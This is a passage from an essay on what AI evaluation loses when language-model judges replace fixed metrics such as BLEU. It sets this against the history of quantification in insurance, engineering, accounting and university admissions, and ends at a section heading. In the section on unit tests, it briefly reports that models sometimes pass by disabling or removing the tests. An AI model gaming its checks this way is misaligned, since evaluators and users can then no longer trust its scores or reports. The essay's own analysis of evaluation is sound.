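# What is lost when model judges replace fixed metrics in AI evaluation

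## How fixed metrics and model judges produce a score

AI evaluation means giving an AI system a set of tasks and scoring its outputs. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a system, and outsiders use them to decide how far to trust it. For a long time most scores came from fixed metrics, which are scoring procedures set in advance that give the same output the same score no matter who runs them. The simplest example is counting correct answers on a multiple-choice test. Since 2023 a growing share of scores has come from model judges, which are language models that evaluators ask to score, rank or pass an AI system's outputs.

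Many earlier institutions moved in the opposite direction, replacing expert judgment with numbers that anyone could compute by rule, and historians have explained what they gained. Whether AI evaluation is now losing those gains depends on how fixed metrics and model judges work, especially on what someone must write down before each can be used.

### What a fixed metric needs

A fixed metric needs test items (single questions or problems), an answer key and a rule. The key usually holds the right answer to each item. In fields such as translation, where many answers are acceptable, it holds one or more references, which are answers written by professionals. The rule computes a score from the system's output and the key, without requiring any judgment from the person who runs it.

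Suppose the item is the French sentence "Le chat est sur le tapis", the reference is "The cat is on the mat", and a translation system produces the candidate "A cat sits on the rug". Exact match gives 1 for a sentence identical to the reference and 0 for anything else, so the candidate gets 0. A more lenient rule counts matching words. Three of the candidate's six words ("cat", "on", "the") occur in the reference, so its single-word precision is 3/6. Only one of its five pairs of neighbouring words, "on the", occurs in the reference, so its two-word precision is 1/5. No run of three or four words matches.

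BLEU, which translation researchers adopted because it was cheap and repeatable, combines precisions of this kind. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the calculation. It starts by clipping the counts: a word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the" would have a precision of 6/6. With clipping it gets 2/6. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

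BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. If it is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate. The penalty stops a system from scoring well with a few safe words. The candidate "The cat" has perfect one-word and two-word precision, but the reference is three times as long, so the penalty multiplies its score by about 0.14.

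Our candidate is the same length as the reference, so BLEU applies no length penalty. If BLEU used only runs of one and two words, the score would be √(1/2 × 1/5), or about 0.32. The usual version, which uses runs of up to four words, gives 0 because a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over an entire test corpus before dividing, which makes such zeros rare. BLEU therefore measures a system's output over many sentences and is a poor guide to the quality of any one of them.

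Even this rule leaves some details open. An evaluator who counts the full stop as a word gets precisions of 4/7 and 1/6 for the same sentence. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that BLEU programs gave inconsistent scores because they handled such details differently. Once an evaluator has recorded the choice, though, anyone with the two sentences can repeat the calculation by hand.

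### What a model judge needs

A model judge also needs test items and may use an answer key, but several components replace the fixed metric's rule. The evaluator chooses a model, writes a prompt containing the question and the answer to be marked, and usually adds a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted. The model replies in ordinary text, and a small program called a parser extracts the verdict. In NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation tool, the user defines the score range, rubric, prompt template and parser.

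Evaluators should also record the exact model version, the company that serves it and the sampling settings, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. Even at temperature zero, which should remove chance, outputs vary, partly because providers process requests in batches. Two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

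The parser can also fail if the judge's reply is in the wrong format. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested three models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that gave the method its name. Up to 3.8 percent of the replies from two of them were in the wrong format. Current prompts are written with strict format rules to try to prevent this. The prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) requires a single structured object, with no extra text, that labels the severity of each error "minor", "major" or "critical".

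*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses notation from an earlier survey to describe a judge as a function E. Its inputs are the type of evaluation (one answer at a time, or a comparison), the criteria, the item and any references. Its outputs are a result, an explanation and feedback. BLEU would fit the same notation, with a result as its only output, but its E is the arithmetic above, whereas a judge's E is a neural network whose steps nobody can write out as a rule.

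Rubric judges in translation often follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that professional annotators use. Under one widely used MQM prompt, which appears in full in *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), the model lists errors under headings such as accuracy, fluency and terminology, and grades each as critical, major or minor. Minor errors are those that "do not disrupt the flow or hinder comprehension". In the cat translation, such a judge might list two minor errors: "A" where the French has "the", and "sits" where it has only "is". It would probably accept "rug", since "tapis" can mean either a rug or a mat. With a common weighting of five points for a major error and one for a minor error, the score is −2. If the model graded "A" as major on another run, the score would be −6. The score can change in this way because only the subtraction follows a fixed rule, while the model's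 judgment determines which errors it finds and how it grades them.

A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on quality, rather than a score computed from separately scored parts by a stated rule. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT models give each translation a single score. Such a judge might give the cat sentence 80 out of 100 and add a paragraph of reasons, but nobody could recompute the 80 from them. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies in which judges explained their scores and found none that had tested whether the explanations were faithful.

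Human raters judged translations holistically long before language models did. Papineni and colleagues describe the evaluations before BLEU as "holistic scoring by committees of raters" and complain that nobody could tell whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point scale.

### From fixed rule to overall verdict

Much of today's evaluation falls between BLEU and the bare 80. Unit tests are near the fixed end. They are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A test for a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and pass it only if it returns 1, 2, 3. Any correct program passes, however it is written, so unit tests avoid BLEU's dependence on wording. But they cover only the cases someone thought of, and the International Network's guidance warns that models sometimes pass by disabling or removing the tests.

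Learned scorers are harder to classify. For *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict the score a human annotator would give a translation, based on the translation, its source sentence and a reference. The weights are frozen after training, so the same input gives the same score as long as everyone runs the same software. Under that condition, COMET meets the definition of a fixed metric, although no one could calculate its scores by hand. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's English–German translations with the same weights under two versions of the COMET package, and got 0.796 and 0.837. When they ran the network at reduced numerical precision on an ordinary processor, the English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while the share of system pairs that it ranked as humans did fell from 88.5 to 38.5 percent. COMET also gives an empty translation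 a positive score, whereas BLEU would give it zero.

A judge that matches answers to a key has only narrow discretion. If the key is "Paris" and the system replies "It's Paris, of course", exact match marks the reply wrong, while a judge only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions without a reference answer, and it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then put that solution into the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, and the reference was GPT-4's own work, not an expert's, but the improvement makes sense because a model comparing two answers has less room to go wrong than one deciding what is true.

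A rubric leaves more to the judge, and much depends on how the rubric is worded. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how several papers measured the fluency of summaries. The papers all drew on the same human ratings and reported their results as fluency, but they gave their judges different instructions. The original annotators had used a scale from 1 to 5 and a short definition. One later paper used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition, another used scales up to 5 and up to 100, and a third asked which of two summaries was "more fluent" without defining the word.

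Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured how much instructions affect a model judge's accuracy. They gave GPT-5.2 eight different sets of instructions for marking errors in English–Russian translations. They compared its marks with those of professional linguists using F1, which combines the share of the linguists' marked errors that the model found with the share of the model's own marks that were right. F1 ranged from 27.0 to 39.3. More detail did not always help, as full definitions of every error type scored lower (31.2) than a brief description of the task (34.2). Full definitions with examples scored highest.

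A judge that gives one overall verdict is the furthest from a fixed metric. The evaluator specifies only a model and a question, and nearly everything that decides the score happens inside the model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a mental-health study in which model judges agreed very little with human raters, and suggests the study's ten-point scale and overly broad criteria as possible reasons.

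These differences don't show in the form of the score. A unit test is a fixed metric but returns only "pass" or "fail", while a holistic judge can return a number to two decimal places without being fixed. In one table, Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4's scores as 86.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that a program marks against a key, and 8.99 on MT-Bench, the average of 160 marks out of ten that GPT-4 itself gave as judge. A reader can't tell from the table alone which score someone else could recompute.

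### Reliability, validity and agreement

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. If a judge gives the cat sentence 80 on each of five runs, it is reliable on that sentence. It would be unreliable if it gave 60, then 90, then 75. BLEU is reliable by construction because its formula always gives the same score for the same inputs.

Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure, and BLEU doesn't guarantee it. Ignoring capitals, all six words and four of the five word pairs in the candidate "The mat is on the cat" occur in the reference, so the two-word version of BLEU gives it 0.89, compared with 0.32 for the candidate about the cat on the rug. Yet when Papineni and colleagues compared three machine translators and two human ones, they found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of English speakers. Validity therefore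 depends on what a score is used for, since a metric can rank whole systems well and still give a single sentence an absurd score.

A judge can also be perfectly reliable but invalid. For example, a judge that passes everything is completely consistent, but its verdicts carry no information about quality. Real judges can come close to this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

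Evaluators usually check a judge by its agreement, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the ground truth. The ground truth is the labels they treat as correct, usually from experts or an answer key. Agreement can depend heavily on how many of the answers are right. A judge that passes every answer has 90 percent agreement on a set where 90 of 100 answers are right, but only 50 percent where half are right.

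The best-known agreement figure in the field also depends on what the researchers counted. Zheng and colleagues showed pairs of chatbot answers to GPT-4 and to human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which include cases where GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers changed places. With ties counted, agreement on the first question of each conversation was 66 percent between GPT-4 and the experts, and 63 percent among the experts. GPT-4 still matches the human level, but that level is much lower. Agreement by pure chance would also be lower, at 33 percent with ties compared with 50 percent without.

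Human annotations used as ground truth can be unreliable. When Popov and colleagues compared one professional linguist's error marks with those of two others, F1 was only 45.5. Their best judge, which merges the output of three models, reached 52.1 against the same two linguists, so it matched their marks better than the first linguist did. The linguist was better at picking the stronger of two translations, at 75.3 percent against the judge's 69.3.

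### Where judges are in use

By 2026 model judges are routine. The International Network's guidance says that grading in automated evaluation is done "often by an LLM", and according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) evaluations by a single judge are common on public leaderboards and inside companies. In translation, the field BLEU was made for, Popov and colleagues call judges a standard tool and say theirs costs about a twentieth as much as expert annotation. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies that used judges. A smaller review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), found OpenAI's GPT models among the judges in 36 of 49 studies and as the only judges in 27. Education researchers use judges to mark short answers and essays. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports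 meaningful alignment with human markers as long as the criteria are explicit.

Some judges now make decisions as well as assign scores. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) built a translation system that drafts several versions of each passage and has language models vote between pairs of them to choose which one the reader gets. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes judges that continuously check whether deployed AI systems comply with European law and shut out models that score below a threshold. On 49 test cases, the four small models Dussert tested as judges agreed with the ground truth 51.5 to 69.1 percent of the time.

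## Why institutions replaced expert judgment with numbers

During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, engineers, accountants and government officials gave up much of their freedom to decide case by case and began to justify their decisions with calculations that followed published rules. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that officials and experts turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them and they lack the power to refuse. The numbers may also be more accurate, but that isn't the main reason for adopting them. Porter rejects the common explanation that other fields copied the use of numbers from physics because it had succeeded there.

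The order in which the sciences took up statistics supports this. A test of statistical significance is a rule for deciding whether chance alone could easily have produced a result. According to Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, such rules entered the sciences through weaker and more exposed fields. In psychology, these were educational testing and parapsychology, the study of things like telepathy, where researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could get. In medicine, statistical methods came with American regulators' efforts to control drug companies. If such rules had spread simply because they were the best way to find the truth, physicists might have adopted them first. But according to Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), leading high-energy physicists judge one another's reliability from personal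 knowledge and leave much of the disciplined technical work to lower-status staff.

Porter grants that psychologists and sociologists also had good scientific reasons for using statistics, but the case for accuracy is stronger than Porter suggests. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those from a formula, and found the formulas about ten percent more accurate on average. So a rule can be worth having even where everyone trusts the expert. Still, accuracy can't explain why some professions adopted public rules while others with access to the same mathematics did not.

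### Mechanical and disciplinary objectivity

People can mean two different things when they call a judgment objective. Mechanical objectivity means following explicit rules that leave no room for personal discretion. Adding up a column of figures is objective in this sense, because every clerk who adds correctly gets the same total. Disciplinary objectivity means the agreement of trained experts who trust one another's judgment. Three radiologists have this kind of objectivity when they each see a tumour in the same scan, even though none of them could write down a rule that would let an untrained person see it.

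The difference matters most to outsiders. Someone who doubts the clerk can redo the sum, but checking the radiologists' judgment takes another radiologist, which doesn't help a person who distrusts radiologists in general. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" for this reason. Informal knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while explicit rules suit people who have never met. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses this theme in his work on portable information.

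Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, also historians of science, show in *Objectivity* (2007) that the mechanical ideal is fairly recent. They studied scientific atlases, the collections of pictures that teach researchers what a skeleton or a crystal looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers felt a duty to improve on what they saw, so an anatomist would correct a particular skeleton's flaws to show the perfect type. By the later nineteenth century, many scientists considered this a vice and tried to let instruments and fixed procedures record nature with as little interference as possible. The book gives the example of Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as a brief flash lit them up. His published drawings were symmetrical, but when he photographed the splashes in 1894, they were lopsided. Many of his original sketches had been lopsided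 too, but he had left them out as accidents.

In Daston and Galison's account, scientists such as Worthington, whom nobody had accused of cheating, imposed mechanical objectivity on themselves because they were afraid of seeing what they wanted to see. In Porter's cases, outsiders impose it on experts because they fear favouritism or incompetence. A fixed metric in AI evaluation can help with both problems by making it harder for developers to fool themselves or their customers about their own system.

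Daston and Galison also describe a return to judgment in the twentieth century. Scientists found that strictly mechanical images were often hard to use, because they reproduced every accidental detail and left readers to work out what mattered. In 1941, Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity. They thought a practised eye could find things in the recordings that measured indices missed, so they set out to train their readers to see them. Daston and Galison call this trained judgment. One person could pass it on to another. A doctor who studied the atlas could learn to recognise a seizure, and could then disagree with the Gibbses about a particular recording.

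### Four professions under pressure

An actuary works out what a life insurance company must charge and how much it must keep in reserve to pay future claims. In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons examined whether British insurers were sound. *On the First Parliamentary Committee of Insurance* (Hendriks, 1854) put the number of life insurers at about 200 and the sums they had insured at £150 million or more. A young customer might pay premiums for decades before anyone learned whether the company could meet the claim, and many companies didn't last nearly that long. According to *The Third Period of Assurance*, an article in The Spectator on the committee's report, promoters had proposed 311 companies, of which 140 had completed their registration and only 96 were still in business. The article added that fraud had turned out to be rarer than people feared.

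One remedy was a standard test that the government could apply to every company's books. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms told the committee that no such test was possible, because a company's soundness depended on judgment and discretion. They warned that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to some brilliant mathematician fresh from university "without any experience whatever". Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes the key passages from Porter's book.

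These arguments were self-interested, but the one about uniform errors is good. A mortality table gives the share of people who die at each age. If each actuary chooses a table to suit the company's own customers, some will choose badly and their companies will fail. But if the state prescribes a single table and it is wrong, every company will be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

The actuaries mostly got their way. Their own journal's introduction to *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations* noted with satisfaction that the recommendations closely matched resolutions the Institute of Actuaries had adopted that April. The committee did propose one fixed rule, a minimum capital of £10,000, which Hendriks thought far too small. But Hagendijk's review of Porter's book says the actuaries "successfully resisted outside pressures" to make their criteria explicit.

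But insurers kept failing. Between 1844 and 1868, 219 offices opened and 170 closed, according to a parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard. An Act of 1870 then required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances at intervals and send a summary to the Board of Trade on a prescribed form. Actuaries still chose their own methods, but they had to state on the form which mortality table and interest rate they had used. A later article in The Spectator welcomed the first official report on these returns because it let "an ordinary man" choose an insurer intelligently. Booth (2007), in *'Freedom with Publicity'*, finds that actuaries supported this arrangement and that it lasted until 1946, when it began to break down in stages. British actuaries still have a good deal of independence. The Morris Review of 2005 called for closer scrutiny of their advice and clearer lines of accountability,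 but the government has since dropped a plan to put the regulation of actuaries into law, according to *UK review of actuarial regulation*, a statement by their professional body, the IFoA.

French state engineers were even more secure. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées planned roads, bridges and canals, and in the nineteenth century it helped decide which railway lines the state should support. Its members could do elaborate economic calculations, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring the usefulness of public works in 1844, more than ninety years before American law required anything similar for flood control. Yet they too resisted pressure to turn their judgment into rules that anyone could apply. Hagendijk reports Porter's explanation that the engineers formed a professional elite at the heart of a centralised state. They could calculate when it helped and use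 the results as they saw fit. This comparison is some of Porter's best evidence because it shows that having the technique for a public rule isn't enough to make a profession adopt one.

American accountants had much less protection. After the stock market crash of 1929, investors had good reason to doubt company accounts, and in 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the market. Leading accountants argued, much as the actuaries had, that their work was an art of interpretation, that numbers alone often misled, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Porter writes that they largely failed. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the SEC from dictating everything.

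Surfing Complexity quotes the accountant Walter Wilcox, who was still protesting in 1941 that cost is "a very elusive concept". Suppose a company bought a factory for $1 million in 1928 and could have sold it for $400,000 in 1933. If its accountant reports the purchase price, anyone can check the figure against the invoice, but no buyer would pay that much. An estimate of the current value may be closer to the truth, but investors then have to trust the accountant, whose client would like the estimate to be high. Standard accounts were more reliable but sometimes less valid. They also gave accountants some protection, since an auditor whose favourable opinion proved wrong could expect lawsuits from investors.

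The history of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and navigation works, shows how a rule can grow out of years of dispute. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century others usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. The congressional committees that oversaw the Corps rarely examined its calculations closely, because their members wanted projects for their own districts. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study every major US river basin. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes how the Corps quantified some costs and benefits in those studies to impose discipline on its growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its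 estimated costs.

The Act also brought a huge increase in spending, and the opposition grew with it. Railways competed with barges for freight, and electricity companies didn't want to compete with public dams. Both sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it sampled freight traffic, how it estimated the savings over other forms of transport and what interest rates it assumed. Electricity companies complained that the Corps ignored how demand for power varies over the day. These opponents defeated few projects, Porter writes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

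Rival government agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance of flood-control benefits, the Corps's business, and irrigation benefits, the Bureau's. Each agency measured benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Ravetz adds that small and large farmers, with competing interests in the outcome, manipulated the analyses.

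To avoid another such fight, the agencies tried to negotiate common methods. When that failed, they looked for a basis in economic theory and increasingly recruited academic economists to help. The Corps had first needed a procedure that its opponents would find hard to attack, and the theory that now justifies cost-benefit analysis came later.

### From distrust to numbers

Porter's cases suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

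1. Some decisions affect people who distrust whoever makes them.
2. Discretion can hide favour or error.
3. A public rule limits discretion.
4. A public rule can therefore earn trust that judgment cannot.

Nothing in the argument requires the rule to produce better decisions. It can also fail in several places.

Groups that distrust experts differ in how much they have to lose and how much power they have to demand rules. British policyholders in 1853 had more to lose than a railway company in Washington, but the railway company had lawyers and could argue its case at the hearing. People may also demand rules for reasons other than fear of unfair treatment. The railways wanted fewer canals, and disputing the Army Corps of Engineers' calculations was a respectable way to oppose them. A profession may therefore have to adopt rules because it has powerful rivals, even if the public is content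 with its judgment.

It is easier to show that discretion can hide favouritism. In *The Greatest Number* (Florin and Porter), an interview from 2017 onwards, Porter gives the example of a welfare system in which a few officials decide who needs help. He warns that they may respond to the suffering of people near to them, and that the system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. Officials can show this favouritism without any ill will.

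Jerome Karabel's *The Chosen* (2005) describes ill will toward Jewish applicants at selective American universities in the 1920s. Early in the century, Harvard admitted most applicants who passed its entrance examinations. The examinations favoured boys from schools that taught the subjects they tested, but a boy who passed could expect a place whoever his parents were. By 1922, Jewish students made up more than a fifth of the entering class. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, thought this was too many and wanted a quota, but a faculty committee rejected it. Instead, Harvard began to admit boys without an examination if they ranked in the top seventh of their school class. The university hoped to draw more students from the South and West, where few Jewish families lived. But the Jewish share rose to more than 27 percent in 1925.

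Lowell then turned to discretion, writing in a 1925 letter that the way to prevent a further increase in the Jewish share was selection by "a personal estimate of character". From 1926 Harvard capped the size of the class and gave the admissions office wide freedom to weigh character. Its application form already asked for the mother's maiden name and whether the family had ever changed its name. By 1933 the Jewish share had fallen to about 15 percent. Yale and Princeton made similar changes. Since nobody had published a definition of character, a rejected applicant had no way to show that the office had misjudged it. Karabel argues that avoiding such scrutiny was a large part of the policy's purpose.

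The top-seventh plan is also good evidence that a public rule limits discretion. Harvard chose the rule with a particular outcome in mind and still had to admit the students who met it. An examination mark had protected applicants whom the university would rather have turned away. At Harvard the rule protected applicants with very little power from a powerful university. Historians of quantification often write instead about experts who lose their freedom to outsiders, and it is easy to sympathise with those experts.

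Rules limit discretion only to a degree, though. Porter says that they are "never self-enforcing", because it usually takes other experts to tell when someone has broken them. Tax law is a familiar example. Accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new regulations. Each round makes the rules more explicit but harder for an ordinary taxpayer to follow, so a system meant to replace trust in experts ends up needing more of them.

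Discretion can also move from the individual decision into the choice of rule. A cost-benefit analyst has to compare costs that come now with benefits that come later, and does so by discounting, which means counting a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today. For a project that costs C now and brings benefits of B a year for T years, at a discount rate r, the ratio of benefits to costs is

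B/C × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

A dam that costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29 at a discount rate of 3 percent, so it passes the test of the 1936 Act. At 5 percent the ratio is 0.91, and the dam fails. Two analysts who choose these different rates have both followed the rule, and anyone can check their arithmetic, but their choice of rate determines the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* calls the assumptions behind the Corps's analyses central to decisions about federal water projects today. *Army Corps' Project Evaluations*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Corps used economic analysis to identify the plans with the greatest net benefits but relied on other analyses for some of its recommendations.

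Still, publishing the assumption helps. An opponent of the dam can see the 3 percent and argue for 5, whereas an applicant to Harvard in 1927 couldn't argue with an admissions officer's impression of his character. A published rule still involves discretion, but one choice covers many cases and critics can find it.

People may still not trust the result. People in Washington state have argued about flood control in the Chehalis Basin for more than a century. An account published by the Cato Institute describes how cost-benefit analysis failed to end the deadlock and even added to it, and calls the case typical. The basin may have harder conflicts than most, and one case can't show how often numbers calm a dispute. But it does show why we should conclude only that a public rule *can* earn trust. The parties also have to accept the rule, or at least the people who chose it.

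Counting benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" gave a dollar gained by a large landowner the same weight as a dollar gained by a family about to lose its home, so a project could pass even if nearly all the gains went to people who were already rich. In American schools, Porter notes, standardised mental tests strengthened principals against teachers. They also reassured parents who suspected that a teacher had held their child back. The same score can help both a powerful administrator and a worried parent while weakening a teacher who knows the child better than either of them.

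### What to expect when judgment returns

If Porter is right, people accept judgment from experts whom they trust or can't overrule, and demand rules from the rest. A team that uses a model judge to compare two drafts of its own product is a little like a group of physicists. Its members know the judge's tendencies, can read the answers themselves and will suffer the consequences of a mistake. A customer comparing rival products has much less information, and a company that has just lost a comparison has good reason to ask how the judge reached its verdict. Companies will therefore probably accept model judges easily for internal use, while competitors and regulators who depend on the scores will probably demand fixed prompts, named versions and published rubrics. The International Network's advice on what evaluators should record is an early sign of this. People will then probably dispute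 the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, just as the Corps's opponents disputed freight samples and interest rates.

A return to judgment can go well. Doctors learned from the Gibbses' atlas to see things that a measurement missed. In the interview with Florin and Porter, Porter says it is quite possible to let professional discretion temper rules. Reiss, in *Struggling over the Soul of Economics*, argues that economics needs more expert judgment than its traditional ideal of objectivity allows, but that giving judgment more room won't be enough by itself. In these cases, though, the people making the judgments have training and colleagues.

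A model judge has no profession behind it that could strike it off a register. When the actuaries asked Parliament to rely on them in 1853, they had an institute, and their careers and reputations would suffer if they were wrong. The company that made a model judge also has a reputation to protect, but it may sell the systems the model judges. Agreement between several model judges is also different from disciplinary objectivity. Experts' agreement carries weight partly because they can criticise and correct one another over years of work, while two models may agree because they learned from much the same text.

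A model judge isn't a transparent rule either. An evaluator can publish the prompt and the rubric, but nobody can work out the verdict from them the way a critic can recompute the value of a dam. This makes the actuaries' warning about uniform errors more serious, because they were objecting to a public rule, whose mistakes anyone who studied it could have seen. If OpenAI's GPT models share a blind spot, the many healthcare studies that used no other judge may share it too, and readers have no formula to check for it.

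In other ways a model judge is easier to hold to account than Lowell's admissions office was. An outsider with access to the model can submit the same answer a thousand times under different names and see whether the score changes, which would be impractical with a human official. The model also has no personal ties to applicants, so suspicion of favouritism falls mainly on the people who chose it and wrote its instructions.

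The pressures are different as well. Porter's accountants and engineers gave up their discretion unwillingly, under attack from outsiders. AI researchers also faced outside pressure when they adopted fixed metrics, because a sceptical DARPA, the US military's research agency, demanded measurable progress in return for funding. But no outsider has forced them to adopt model judges. Many have done so because BLEU and similar metrics give poor scores to good answers, which is a complaint about validity rather than trust. Readers can learn little from Porter's history about how much validity researchers will gain, but more about what happens once people with opposing interests start to depend on the scores.

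The British insurance returns after 1870 may be the closest precedent for a workable compromise, since actuaries still used their own judgment but had to disclose the assumptions behind it. This was useful because a second actuary could redo the valuation with the same mortality table and interest rate and object to the result. Publishing a model judge's prompt lets a second evaluator do the same only if they can also run the same model.

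## How AI research adopted fixed metrics and why it turned to model judges

AI researchers went through much the same change as Porter's accountants and engineers, but several decades later. For about thirty years they judged one another's work by reading it, arguing about it and watching demonstrations. In the late 1980s their main American funder, DARPA, began to insist on measured results, and by the 2000s a score on a shared test was the usual way to show that an idea worked. Researchers have since brought back some of the old judgment by using model judges, largely because the tests missed things people cared about.

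### Peers and demonstrations

Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives and 45 interviews. They distinguish two ways of evaluating research. In organic evaluation, a handful of reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and over the following years other researchers either build on it or ignore it. They weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and theoretical importance, without fixed weights. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one quality or a few, standardises the measurement and gets a clear answer quickly. Organic evaluation of a theory about a bacterium can take years, but a drug based on the theory needs a trial with a definite result.

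Organic evaluation works badly when researchers can't agree on what good work looks like, as the founders of AI could not. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that imitated human thinking, John McCarthy wanted formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules working together. McCarthy later admitted that they had "separate empires" and talked to each other too little. No experiment could settle their differences, so they demonstrated their programs on toy problems, like moving virtual blocks around a table. They also made predictions, such as Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

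For a long time their funder, DARPA, didn't mind. Its early policy was to fund people instead of projects, and from 1963 it gave millions of dollars a year to a few groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The older ones remembered "patient money" that came without required results. One described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" At conferences everybody knew everybody, and another researcher called the field "higher trust" than it is now. On Porter's account, a close-knit group like this can do without public rules.

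The trust didn't extend very far, though. Edward Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, recalled that students of a few famous researchers were "in" and others were out. Koch and Peterson also quote a history that DARPA commissioned of its computing programme in the 1980s. According to it, programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" so as not to embarrass one another in front of them. A manager had to watch the speakers for nervousness and the other researchers for boredom. Disciplinary objectivity depends on experts who are willing to criticise one another, and these researchers were unwilling to do so in front of the managers who needed that criticism.

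John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had attacked this way of working much earlier. In 1966 he led a committee that gave the National Academy of Sciences a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation. In 1969 he wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

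Pierce's criticism did a lot of damage. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, who once headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. Other parts of AI collapsed in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules that engineers collected from experts. These programs could use only the information someone had typed in. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule connecting such diseases with the patient's sex.

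### The common task method

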